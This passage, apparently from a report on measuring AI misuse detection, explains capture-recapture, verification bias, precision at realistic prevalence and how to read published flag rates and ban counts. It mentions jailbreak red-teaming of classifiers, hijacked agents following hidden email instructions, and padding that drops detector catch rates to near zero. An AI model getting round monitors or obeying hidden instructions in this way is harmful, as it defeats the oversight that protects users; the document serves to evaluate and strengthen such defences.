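Closure is easy to arrange if both searches use the same month of logs and run before any of those logs are deleted. If the platform deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days and the investigators start on day 31, they will find only conversations the classifier flagged. The overlap will be complete, and the classifier will seem to have caught everything.

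Matching is harder when investigators record accounts or incidents instead of conversation numbers. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from several incomplete logs. In one simulated setting, the 95% intervals contained the true count 95% of the time when records were matched by exact identifiers, but only 40% of the time when they were matched by what the action did.

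Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, offer a method for cases where no matching is possible. Two inspectors examine the same items, and each records only how many defects they found in each item. An item with more defects gives both inspectors more to find, so their counts tend to rise and fall together:

average defects per item ≈ (average count of one inspector × average count of the other) / covariance of their counts

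A company could try this with accounts as the items and malicious conversations as the defects, but the formula assumes that defects follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Malicious conversations cluster in a few accounts, so their variance across accounts is higher than the mean. If it were ten times the mean, the estimate would be a tenth of the true value.

False entries inflate the estimate because they lengthen a list without adding to the overlap. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) mentions a similar problem in ecology, where errors in genetic samples create "ghost" animals that nobody recaptures. It also shows that if one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true total divided by the other list's precision. The classifier's precision is 29%, so using its unverified flags multiplies the platform's estimate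 by 3.5. Reviewers can prevent this by checking the flags before anyone compares the lists.

### Why overlapping searches miss the same conversations

The last row of the table is the hardest to fix. Suppose that 7,500 of the platform's malicious conversations are obvious and 2,500 come from people who hide their purpose. Both searches do much better on the obvious ones:

| | Malicious | Flagged | Found by investigators | Found by both |
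|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 7,500 | 7,250 | 975 | 942 |
| Careful | 2,500 | 750 | 25 | 8 |
| All | 10,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 950 |

Within each row, the searches are independent. But almost all the conversations on the investigators' list are obvious ones, which the classifier is good at catching, so it flagged 95% of the list. The company would conclude that the classifier's detection rate is 95% and that it missed about 420 conversations, when it actually missed 2,000.

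The usual confidence interval does not reflect this error. With an overlap of 950, it runs from about 8,310 to 8,530, which is narrower than the interval of about 9,700 to 10,290 when the assumptions hold. Collecting more cases in the same way would narrow the interval further without correcting the estimate.

To see how the bias arises, let a be the chance that the classifier catches a given malicious conversation and b the chance that the investigators do. Both can vary between conversations. If neither search affects the other, the expected overlap is the malicious total times the average of a × b, which equals āb̄ plus the covariance of a and b. This gives:

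estimate ≈ true total × āb̄ / (āb̄ + covariance of a and b)

The estimate is too low whenever the conversations that are easy for the classifier to find are also easy for the investigators to find. But the covariance is zero if either a or b is the same for every malicious conversation, so only one of the two searches needs to be equally likely to find them all to avoid this bias.

Searches can also affect each other directly. If investigators start from the classifier's flags, the overlap will be far too large. If they skip flagged accounts to avoid repeating work, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, give public health examples of both too much and too little overlap. Death certificates and hospital records both tend to include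 the more severe cancer cases, while clinics in different areas may share almost no patients.

### Adjusting for dependence

With three or more lists, a company can use a *log-linear model* to allow for some dependence. The model writes the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of a baseline, a term for each list and a term for any pair of lists that tend to catch the same items. Three lists, A, B and C, give seven observed counts and one unknown, the number missed by all three. If the model includes every pair, its estimate is:

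missed by all = (A only × B only × C only × all three) / (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

The estimate can be very unstable. Sun and colleagues illustrate their notation with 100 individuals, of whom 49 are on no list. One individual is on all three lists, and the formula estimates a total of 125. If two were on all three, the estimate would be 200. The model also has to assume no further three-way dependence among the lists, which the data can't confirm.

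A simpler model allows dependence only between the classifier and the investigators. In effect, it merges their lists and compares the result with a third list, such as tips from other companies. In the example with obvious and careful attackers, the merged list has 8,050 conversations. If tips led to 400 malicious conversations and 322 of those were on the merged list, the estimate would be 8,050 × 400/322, or 10,000. But the tips have to be independent of both other searches. If other companies also notice mainly the obvious attackers, the estimate will still be too low.

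Theodoro tested this simpler model on real record losses, using software to replay recorded AI agent sessions while shutting down parts of the logging system, so about 7% of the roughly 330 actions in each run were in no log. Two of the logs tended to fail together. The third record came instead from the final state of the files and messages that the agents had changed. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, but in only 10 when the third record was left out. Another 23 runs broke rules that Theodoro had set in advance, and counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.

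This is good evidence that a different kind of record can correct for shared failures. However, nobody in the experiment was trying to hide. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more records of actions that the final state couldn't show. The intervals then contained the true value only 19% of the time and were barely wider than before.

Sun and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to choose a plausible range for the dependence and report the resulting range of totals. For two lists:

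total = number on either list + odds ratio × (first list only × second list only / both)

For the example with an overlap of 950, the estimated total is 8,050 + 371 × the odds ratio. If the company assumes an odds ratio between 1 and 2, the total is between about 8,420 and 8,790. A range of 1 to 10 gives about 8,420 to 11,760. Sampling error would widen both ranges. The true odds ratio is about 5.3, so only the wider range contains the true total of 10,000. The company can't calculate the odds ratio from the overlap alone, so it has to choose a range based on what it knows about the two searches. If it is confident only that the dependence is positive, it can use 8,420 as a lower bound.

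Anne Chao's lower bound, published in 1987, uses repeated catches of the same item. Suppose the classifier catches each malicious account at random times, more often for some accounts than others. If it catches f₁ accounts exactly once and f₂ exactly twice:

accounts never caught ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

The two sides are equal if every account has the same catch rate. When rates differ, more accounts go uncaught than the formula implies, because the hardest accounts to catch rarely appear in the data. If 1,200 accounts were caught once and 400 twice, at least 1,800 were probably never caught.

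Chao's bound allows for differences between attackers, but AI companies often ban an account after the first catch. A banned account can't be caught again, so f₂, the number of accounts caught exactly twice, is too small, and the lower bound can exceed the true total. False positives also raise the bound, because many of them will be accounts flagged only once. To use the bound, a company would need confirmed catches from a period before it acted on them.

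### Using a random sample as one of the lists

Showing that two existing searches are independent is hard, but a company can create an independent one. If it draws conversations at random from all its logged traffic, an obvious malicious conversation and a careful one have the same chance of selection. The covariance is then zero, even if the classifier catches some malicious conversations much more often than others. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, call the random sample an *anchor stream*. Their method requires the other list's entries to be correct but makes no assumptions about how the list was compiled.

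On the platform, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about 10 malicious ones. If the classifier had flagged 8 of them, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would be 8,000 × 10/8, or 10,000. But with only 10 malicious conversations in the sample, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 44% to 97%, so the malicious total could be anywhere from about 8,200 to 18,000. Using a random sample avoids a potentially large bias but makes the estimate much less precise.

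Doerfler and colleagues reduce the imprecision by using something that Lincoln-Petersen ignores, which is the sampling rate. The platform knows that it read one conversation in every 1,000. It also has the 8,000 confirmed cases and doesn't need to estimate them again. Only the misses have to be scaled up:

malicious total ≈ confirmed cases on the existing list + malicious conversations found only in the sample / sampling rate

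This gives 8,000 + 2/0.001, which is also 10,000, but with a smaller standard error. Let k be the number of malicious conversations expected in the sample and d the detection rate. When malicious conversations are rare and the sample is a small part of the traffic, the relative standard errors are approximately:

| Method | Relative standard error | On the platform (k = 10, d = 80%) |
|---|---|---|
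| Random sample alone | 1/√k | 32% |
| Lincoln-Petersen | √((1 − d)/d) / √k | 16% |
| Confirmed cases plus scaled-up misses | √(1 − d) / √k | 14% |

Lincoln-Petersen is better than the sample alone only if the existing list contains more than half of the cases. In one of Doerfler and colleagues' simulations, 500 of 10,000 people had a disease, and the existing list caught about 38% of them. With a random sample of 1,000 people, the estimates had a standard deviation of 65 cases for the sample alone, 89 for Chapman's version of Lincoln-Petersen, and 52 for the method that scales up only the misses.

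They also applied these methods to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta to estimate how many had a recurrence. Hospital reports had identified 64 confirmed recurrences. Reviewers then read the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, only 12 of which were among the 64.

| Method | Estimated recurrences | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 160 | 113 to 206 |
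| Chapman | 159 | 120 to 263 |
| Confirmed cases plus scaled-up misses | 162 | 130 to 204 |

The three estimates are close, and all imply that the hospital reports missed more than half of the recurrences. The method works well here partly because the reviewers could read a fifth of all the records and because about 15% of patients had a recurrence, which is 150 times the platform's prevalence.

For the platform, scaling up the misses is nearly the same as using the earlier stratified sample, which had a standard error of 15%. The capture-recapture version has the advantage that it can include malicious conversations found in any other way. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* that an analyst can merge several dependent lists into one before comparing it with the random sample.

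Here it helps to tell the investigators to skip flagged conversations, because every additional confirmed case is one less to estimate, though the same instruction would ruin a Lincoln-Petersen estimate. If the investigators found 1,000 of the 2,000 conversations that the classifier had missed, the standard error would fall from 14% to 10%.

Ge and colleagues also correct for false entries on the existing list. Their estimate multiplies the length of the list by its precision, which comes from the flagged items that happen to be in the random sample:

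malicious total ≈ precision × all entries on the list + malicious conversations found only in the sample / sampling rate

The platform's sample would include about 28 flagged conversations, 8 of them malicious, so the estimated precision would be 29%. Multiplying this by the 27,980 flagged conversations gives 8,000 malicious ones, and adding the 2,000 misses again gives 10,000. But a precision estimated from 28 conversations is so uncertain that the overall standard error doubles to 28%. If reviewers also read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged conversations, which would take about 50 hours, the standard error would fall to 15%.

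Finding the malicious conversations that detection missed takes the most reading. To estimate the detection rate to within five percentage points, the platform would need a simple random sample containing about 250 malicious conversations, which means reading about 250,000 conversations.

### Published uses and the case against the method

No published study appears to use capture-recapture to estimate malicious requests to AI models. The closest AI example is Theodoro's count of unlogged agent actions, which concerns lost records, not abuse. Theodoro works on a commercial product that routes AI traffic, although the experiments used nothing from it.

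Researchers have made a few related proposals for social media. *Studying Fake News via Network Analysis* (2018) suggests using the overlap between two ways of tracing a false story's spread to estimate how many people it reached. It recommends tracing the story on different platforms, such as Facebook and Twitter, because two methods on the same platform are less likely to be independent.

Pihur (2022), in *A Stochastic Model for Estimating the Number of Offenders and Targets*, uses repeated reports on Snapchat instead of two lists. Some offenders receive one report, others two or more, and many receive none. Pihur assumes that the number of people each offender targets follows a power law, in which most offenders have few targets and a few have a great many. Each target then reports with the same average probability. From the reports that did arrive, the model estimates the share of offenders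 whom nobody reported:

all offenders = reported offenders / (1 − share never reported)

In simulations, the estimates were close to the truth for most reporting rates but varied a lot when only 1% of targets reported. Pihur gives no totals for Snapchat, and acknowledges that the reports can't determine the answer without the power law or a similar assumption. Since private chatbot conversations produce few user reports, an AI company would have to rely on repeated flags, which have the same problems here as in Chao's bound.

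Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, argue against using capture-recapture in content moderation at all. They consider wrongful removals, which a company might try to count from the overlap between those found in an audit and those found through appeals. An obviously wrong removal is more likely both to be judged wrong in the audit and to be appealed. Because of this dependence, and because some mistakes are much easier to find than others, they call the estimate "unstable to the point of uselessness." They propose one-sided bounds based on appeals instead.

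The objection is largely right for a classifier and a team of investigators. In the example with obvious and careful attackers, though, the estimate would be stable at about 8,400 every month, which is arguably worse than an unstable one because nobody would have a reason to doubt it. Log-linear models and bounds on the odds ratio help only if the company has a truly different kind of list or knows roughly how strong the dependence is. Attackers who adapt to whatever gets caught make both less likely.

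The objection is much weaker when one list is a random sample, because random selection can't favor obvious mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues themselves say that audits typically use random samples of removals. The reviewers' judgment can still make the lists dependent. Suppose the platform's reviewers recognize all 8 flagged malicious conversations in the sample but only one of the two unflagged ones, because the other is well disguised. The estimate then falls to 9,000 and the detection rate appears to be 89%. This labeling error would also distort an estimate from the random sample alone, so it is not a reason to ignore the confirmed cases.

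Agarwal and colleagues also say that, at the usual sample sizes and reversal rates in moderation, too few items appear in both the audit and the appeals to compare them individually. This is less of a problem when errors are common. If 5% of removals were wrong and appeals had reversed 40% of those, an audit of 2,000 removals would find about 100 mistakes, 40 of them already reversed. Scaling up the other 60 and adding the known reversals would give a standard error of about 8%, compared with 10% for the audit alone. On the invented platform, where a sample five times as large contains only two missed conversations, the small numbers are a more serious obstacle than the dependence.

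## How a wrong total distorts detection rates and precision

The invented platform's classifier catches 8,000 of its 10,000 malicious conversations. Written in full, the detection rate is:

detection rate = caught / (caught + missed)

Every malicious request that the classifier misses and the company overlooks inflates the reported detection rate. If the company knew of no misses, it would report a rate of 100%.

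### Verification bias

If the company learns of only 200 of its 2,000 misses, it reports a detection rate of 8,000/8,200, or 97.6%, instead of 80%. This error is called *verification bias*, and it arises when reviewers mostly check flagged items, so that misses go uncounted. Medical researchers face the same problem because doctors often confirm only positive results. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the example of a scan for cancer that has spread. Doctors can biopsy the spots that the scan marks as suspicious, but after a clear scan they don't know where to biopsy.

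The size of the bias depends on how unevenly reviewers check. If they check flagged conversations r times as often as unflagged ones, and choose at random within each group, then:

reported odds of detection = r × true odds of detection

The platform's classifier catches 8,000 malicious conversations and misses 2,000, so the true odds of detection are 4 to 1. If reviewers read every flagged conversation and a tenth of the unflagged ones, r is 10 and the reported odds are 40 to 1, a detection rate of 97.6%. With the same review, a classifier that caught half of all malicious conversations would appear to catch 91%, and one that caught a fifth would appear to catch 71%.

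Much milder imbalances in verification also distort the detection rate. *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) simulated a medical test that detects 60% of cases, with doctors verifying 80% of positive results and 40% of negative ones. The test appeared to detect about 75% of cases.

The same routine makes the false positive rate look too high. The platform's reviewers would confirm 19,980 benign conversations among the flagged ones and 997,002 in their tenth of the unflagged ones, giving an apparent false positive rate of 2.0% when the true rate is 0.2%. The company would conclude that its classifier catches nearly everything but bothers too many users. It might then raise the threshold and miss even more malicious conversations. Precision is unaffected, because it depends only on flagged conversations and reviewers read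 all of those.

### The Begg-Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It takes the malicious share among the checked items in each group and applies it to the whole group:

estimated caught = all flagged × malicious share of checked flagged

estimated missed = all unflagged × malicious share of checked unflagged

On the platform, the first line gives 27,980 × 28.6%, or about 8,000. The second line gives 9,972,020 × 200/997,202, or 2,000. The corrected detection rate is therefore 8,000 / (8,000 + 2,000), or 80%.

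This correction uses the same arithmetic as stratified sampling, but analysts often apply it to labels collected for another reason. It assumes that, among conversations with the same flag status, the decision to check one had nothing to do with whether it was malicious. A random sample meets this condition by design, but a set of tips does not. Suppose the company found its 200 misses by reading 1,000 unflagged conversations that outsiders had reported. The correction would then treat a fifth of all unflagged traffic as malicious, giving an estimate of nearly 2,000,000 misses and a detection rate of 0.4%, which is much further from the truth than the uncorrected 97.6%.

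De Groot and colleagues point out that the company can't test the assumption with its data, because the assumption concerns information that nobody recorded. If the company did record what influenced its reviewers, it can apply the correction separately within groups defined by those influences. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* gives this version for breast cancer, where imaging and clinical findings affect which patients have their tissue examined.

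Suppose 1,500 of the platform's misses are among 1,000,000 unflagged conversations from new accounts, and the other 500 are among the remaining 8,972,020. Reviewers distrust new accounts, so they read 10% of the first group and 1% of the second, and find 150 and 5 misses. A correction that ignores account age would give about 8,100 misses and a detection rate of 50%. Correcting each group separately gives 1,500 and 500 misses, and the correct detection rate of 80%.

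Corrections to real data can be very large. Arifin and Yusof reanalyzed a study of diaphanography, which shines light through the breast to look for cancer. Of 900 patients, only 88 had a biopsy. The test had flagged 26 of the 33 found to have cancer, or 79%. The correction lowers this to 29%, with a 95% interval of 13% to 45%. It drops so far because 7 of the 51 biopsied patients with negative results had cancer, and the correction applies that share to hundreds of other patients with negative results. If doctors ordered those 51 biopsies because of other signs of cancer, 29% is too low. In a study of liver scans, where doctors had verified more than half of 650 patients, the correction lowered the detection rate only from 90% to 84%.

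A different bias arises when reviewers check both groups but use different methods. de Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple physical test for ruling out elbow fractures. The plan was to X-ray patients with a positive result and telephone the others after 7 to 10 days to see if they had recovered. The study treated the two checks as interchangeable. But 181 patients with a negative result had X-rays anyway, and de Groot and colleagues used their results to estimate how the test would have done if everyone had been X-rayed. In that estimate, the share of negative results that were correct fell below the 97% the test needed.

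An AI company would have this problem if people checked its flagged conversations and a language model checked the rest. If the model recognized only half of the malicious conversations the platform missed and made no other mistakes, the detection rate would appear to be 89%. If it also marked one in 1,000 benign conversations as malicious, it would count about 10,000 benign conversations as misses, and the rate would appear to be 42%. The company should have the same people check a random sample of each group in the same way.

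### Distorted trends

A company can still learn from month-to-month changes in a biased detection rate if the bias stays the same. But the bias changes when attackers change their methods or when the company changes how hard it looks for malicious requests.

Suppose attackers discover a tactic that the classifier never flags and use it in 10,000 additional conversations. The numbers of flags and confirmed catches don't change, so the company still reports a detection rate of 97.6%, although the true rate has fallen to 40%. A company that relied on an old test set would still report 80%.

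The next month, investigators notice the tactic and engineers retrain the classifier, which now catches 6,000 of the 10,000 new conversations. Because the investigators know what to look for, they find 2,000 of the remaining 6,000 misses.

| Month | Malicious total | Caught | Known misses | Reported detection rate | True detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tactic | 10,000 | 8,000 | 200 | 97.6% | 80% |
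| Tactic in use, unnoticed | 20,000 | 8,000 | 200 | 97.6% | 40% |
| Classifier retrained | 20,000 | 14,000 | 2,000 | 87.5% | 70% |

The published figures show no change in the second month, when abuse doubled. In the third month, abuse stayed the same and the safeguards improved a lot, but catches rose by 75% and the reported detection rate fell by ten points. An outsider would probably conclude that abuse had surged and the classifier had got worse. A company that expects people to judge it by this rate has a reason not to look for misses.

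Growth in ordinary use causes a different distortion. Suppose the original platform gains 10,000,000 benign conversations and no malicious ones. If the classifier flags 0.2% of the new conversations, the number of flags rises from 27,980 to 47,980, but the flag rate falls from 0.28% to 0.24% and precision falls from 29% to 17%. If the new users only want product descriptions and never trigger a flag, the flag rate halves to 0.14% and precision stays at 29%. Either way, the classifier still catches 8,000 of 10,000 malicious conversations, so a company would be wrong to present a lower flag rate as a fall in abuse or a higher number of flags as an increase.

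### Precision at deployment prevalence

Researchers usually test detectors on collections in which attacks are common, because a realistic collection would contain too few to study. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, from October 2026, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has hijacked, for example by hiding instructions in an email the agent reads. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

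The study then tested several detectors itself. One, based on which tools an agent used and how it behaved, had a ranking score (AUROC) of 0.879, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen hijacked session above a randomly chosen harmless one about 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Prevalence doesn't affect this score, which always compares one hijacked session with one harmless session, but it does affect precision. With a threshold chosen to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, the detector caught 77% of attacks in the test data and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. Its precision would be 7.6% if 2% of sessions were hijacked and 0.4% if 0.1% were. In the second case, a security team would have to read about 250 alerts to find one real hijack.

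Precision also varied with the harmless sessions in the test. Some were ordinary, while others were "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks:

| Harmless sessions in the test | Share flagged | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 73% ordinary, 27% hard | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Precision varies threefold across the rows, even though the detector, its threshold and the prevalence are the same in each. A published precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harmless cases the researchers used. A chatbot company with many security professionals among its customers has more hard negatives than one whose customers mostly want recipes, so the same classifier will have lower precision at the first company even if both receive the same share of malicious requests.

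One of the study's detectors, which read the full text of each session, had a ranking score of 0.999 and flagged none of the 825 harmless test sessions. But zero out of 825 is still compatible with a false positive rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, precision could be as low as 15% when one session in 1,000 is hijacked. The detector had also learned differences between the templates used for the harmless and attacked sessions, rather than signs of an attack. For example, the word "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions but only 5% of the attacked ones. On a second benchmark, the detector's ranking score was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

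Researchers often combine precision and the detection rate into a single number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, reject the F1 score for their collection of about 6,200 AI agent transcripts because misuse is common in the collection but rare in real use. The invented platform's classifier would have an F1 score of 0.89 on a test set with 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign conversations. With the same error rates, its F1 score on the platform's real traffic is 0.42.

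Pramod and colleagues instead report the detection rate a monitor achieves while flagging fewer than 10% of benign transcripts. This is a clear improvement because it makes results comparable between collections with different shares of misuse. But a limit of 10% is far too high for rare abuse. If the platform's classifier flagged 10% of benign conversations, it would raise about 999,000 false alarms, and its precision would be 1% even if it caught every malicious conversation. A limit of 0.1% or lower would be more informative, although researchers would need many more benign examples to measure detection rates at that limit.

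An ordinary detection rate counts a flag even if it comes after the agent has finished the harmful task. In the benchmark, Pramod and colleagues count a flag only if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. By this measure, all their monitors did poorly on tasks that the attacker had split into innocent-looking steps. If 3,000 of the platform's 8,000 catches came too late to prevent anything, its detection rate for preventable harm would be 50%.

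*PreAct-Bench*, the test of predicting agents' misconduct, reports precision at its assumed prevalence of 8%. That is better practice than leaving the prevalence unstated, because readers can convert the figure to a prevalence of their own:

new odds that a flag is right = old odds × (new odds of malice / old odds of malice)

The last column below applies this to two of the models in *PreAct-Bench* and to the detector of hijacked agents:

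| Detector | Detection rate | Published precision | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 73% | 89% at 8% prevalence | 9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 86% | 35% at 8% prevalence | 0.6% |
| Detector of hijacked agents | 77% | 7.6% at 2% prevalence | 0.4% |

The conversion assumes that both error rates stay the same, and it can't make up for having too few harmless examples. In *PreAct-Bench*, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% and missed 31% of the unethical cases. With at most 1,000 ethical cases in the test, its false positive rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean a precision of about 19% at a misconduct prevalence of 0.1%. Under *PreAct-Bench*'s lenient standard, a useful monitor misses no more than 25% of unethical cases and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the models met this standard, even at a prevalence of 8%.

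### Reading a flag rate as a false positive rate

When a company runs a new classifier on live traffic, it can immediately measure the share of traffic the classifier flags. Because nearly all traffic is benign, this share can sometimes serve as an estimate of the false positive rate. Two versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block attempts to get help with weapons, illustrate when this estimate is reasonable.

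For the first version, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used 5,000 random conversations from users of Claude's Free and Pro plans. It reports that the classifiers increased the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The paper calls this an increase in false positives, although random traffic can include malicious requests. According to Anthropic's 2025 announcement of the system, the increase was not statistically significant.

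The month-long trial by Cunningham and colleagues was a shadow deployment, where a system runs alongside the live one without affecting users. For the second version, they report a "flag rate" of 0.05%, which they define as the proportion of all queries that the system refused. But *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the same work, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the refused queries were harmless.

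The difference matters more as the flag rate gets lower. An early prototype from Sharma and colleagues refused about 44% of Claude's traffic. Almost all of those refusals must have been false positives, because nobody thinks that 44% of users want chemical weapons. At 0.05%, this reasoning no longer works. Every flag is either a caught malicious query or a false positive, so in 10,000,000 queries the system's 5,000 flags could divide in any of these ways:

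| Malicious queries among the 5,000 flags | False positive rate | Malicious and caught, as a share of all queries | Detection rate if prevalence is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,500 | 0.025% | 0.025% | 25% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 0.05% | 50% |

The flag rate is therefore an upper limit on both the false positive rate and the share of traffic that is malicious and caught, but they can't both reach it. The detection rate can't be higher than the flag rate divided by prevalence. If 0.1% of queries were malicious, a system that flagged 0.05% of all queries would miss at least half of the malicious ones.

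Anthropic's description may still be roughly accurate, since serious attempts to get help with these weapons are probably much rarer than 0.1% of queries. If they make up 0.001% of queries, 98% of the system's flags could be false even if it caught every attempt. But this conclusion assumes a prevalence that the flag rate can't confirm.

The summary also says that refusals fell by 87% from the original system, but the two figures it compares, 0.38% and 0.05%, measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refused conversations over a model without classifiers and covers only chemical weapons, while the 0.05% counts refused queries and also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so refusals fell by about a third from that baseline. Two intermediate designs refused even less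 than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final design needed much less compute and testers found fewer serious weaknesses in it per attempt.

Flag rates also depend on the thresholds that developers choose. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers so that they refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. A low flag rate on other traffic partly reflects that choice, and any malicious WildChat conversations that they refused counted toward the 0.1%.

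### Detection rates from red teams and planted tests

A company can avoid searching for misses by sending its classifier requests that it knows are malicious and counting how many the classifier catches. The company can write these requests itself, as planted tests, or use attempts by a *red team*, people it invites to attack the system. It then knows exactly how many of these requests the classifier missed, but the result may not apply to real attackers.

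Sharma and colleagues found that Claude blocked 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. They built the attempts by disguising ten questions about chemical weapons with methods such as ciphers and translation, and removed prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. This is a sensible way to compare two systems, but the detection rate on live traffic could be higher or lower than 95%, because real attackers ask other questions and many of them probably use no disguise or one that doesn't work.

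Medical researchers call this kind of variation the *spectrum effect*. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study that compares hospital patients who have the infection with patients from an orthopedic clinic, the test detects 97% of infections and wrongly flags 3% of the other patients. In the general population, where many cases are borderline, it detects 72% and wrongly flags 8%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time at the study's rates but 50% of the time at the general population's rates.

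The capture-recapture example with obvious and careful attackers has the same problem. The classifier caught 97% of the 7,500 obvious conversations and 30% of the 2,500 careful ones, or 80% overall. If the company's planted tests all resembled the obvious ones, it would measure a detection rate of 97%, divide its 8,000 catches by 0.97, and estimate that it had missed about 250 conversations instead of 2,000. If half of the tests were obvious and half careful, it would measure 63.5% and estimate about 4,600 misses. To get the right answer, the company would have to know what share of real attackers are careful, which is part of what it is trying to find out.

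Red teams are more realistic because people adapt when an attempt fails, but the results depend on who takes part and how long they try. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' tests, no participant in a paid program found a single jailbreak that got answers to every target question in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, using substantial effort and automated tools. In a public challenge in February 2025, nobody got past all eight levels of Anthropic's system in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack because participants got immediate feedback on whether an answer was good enough, and the company didn't update the classifiers when someone found a weakness.

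The success rate per attempt is also not a miss rate, because on live traffic a person who finds a method that works can reuse or share it. The 198,000 attempts on the final Constitutional Classifiers produced only one serious vulnerability. If 10,000 later conversations exploited it, the effect would be the same as that of the unnoticed tactic above, and the company's test results would not change.

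Small changes by an attacker can also sharply lower a detection rate. In the study of hijacked agents, adding 1,200 characters of padding to the attacker's hidden text lowered one detector's detection rate from 77% to 3% and another's from 68% to zero. The study didn't check whether the padded attacks would still have worked on the agents, so this is evidence of weaknesses in the detectors, not of successful attacks. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the agency's testers got past the safeguards of all four AI platforms they tried, which confirms that misses happen but doesn't show how often.

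Planted tests are more useful for checking whether a safeguard still works. If a classifier caught 97% of a fixed set of requests last month and catches 60% this month, something has broken, regardless of what real attackers are doing. The fault may be in the surrounding software rather than the classifier. During their red-teaming program, Sharma and colleagues found a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful.

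## What AI companies' published abuse figures can support

Outsiders can't sample a company's traffic, so they must rely on what the company publishes. Most published figures count the company's actions, such as banning accounts or reporting users to the authorities, and leave out abuse it missed.

### Ban counts

Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts for July to December 2024. The count fell by 37% to 690,000 in the following six months, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). It then roughly doubled to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many.

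It's tempting to read the last jump as a surge in abuse, but a ban count depends on several things at once:

bans = accounts × share that break the rules × share of rule-breakers caught + wrongful bans

If wrongful bans are few, an eightfold rise requires only that each of the first three terms doubles. Changes in the rules and repeat sign-ups can also raise the count. Here is the evidence that would help to separate the explanations:

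| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| More users | Bans per 1,000 active accounts stayed about the same |
| A larger share of users are abusive | Random samples of accounts from both periods, labeled under one rule, show a rise |
| Better detection | The old detection system catches far fewer accounts when the company runs it on the new traffic |
| Wider grounds for bans | Most of the additional bans are for reasons that the company didn't enforce before |
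| Repeat sign-ups | Many banned accounts share payment details or devices with accounts banned earlier |
| More mistakes | Reviewers who re-examine random bans from both periods find more errors in the later ones |

Anthropic publishes none of this next to its ban counts, but the counts do show what would have to be true if better detection were the only reason bans increased. If the number of rule-breaking accounts stayed the same, Anthropic could have been catching at most 13% of them in late 2025, because it can't be catching more than 100% now. That low a detection rate is possible.

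Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic widened its grounds for banning accounts. For 2024 and early 2025, it attributed bans to violations of its Usage Policy. In 2026 it added violations of its consumer and commercial terms and of its Supported Region Policy, which restricts where people can use Claude. The new wording doesn't prove that Anthropic changed what it counts, since it may have banned such accounts before without mentioning it. A breakdown of bans by reason would settle this, and Anthropic presumably has the data.

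Repeat sign-ups could matter even more, because software can open accounts quickly. Suppose one person runs a script that opens a new account whenever a company bans the last one. A company that bans each account within an hour could record hundreds of bans in a month, while one that takes a month would record a single ban. The first company would have the higher ban count even though it tolerates much less abuse.

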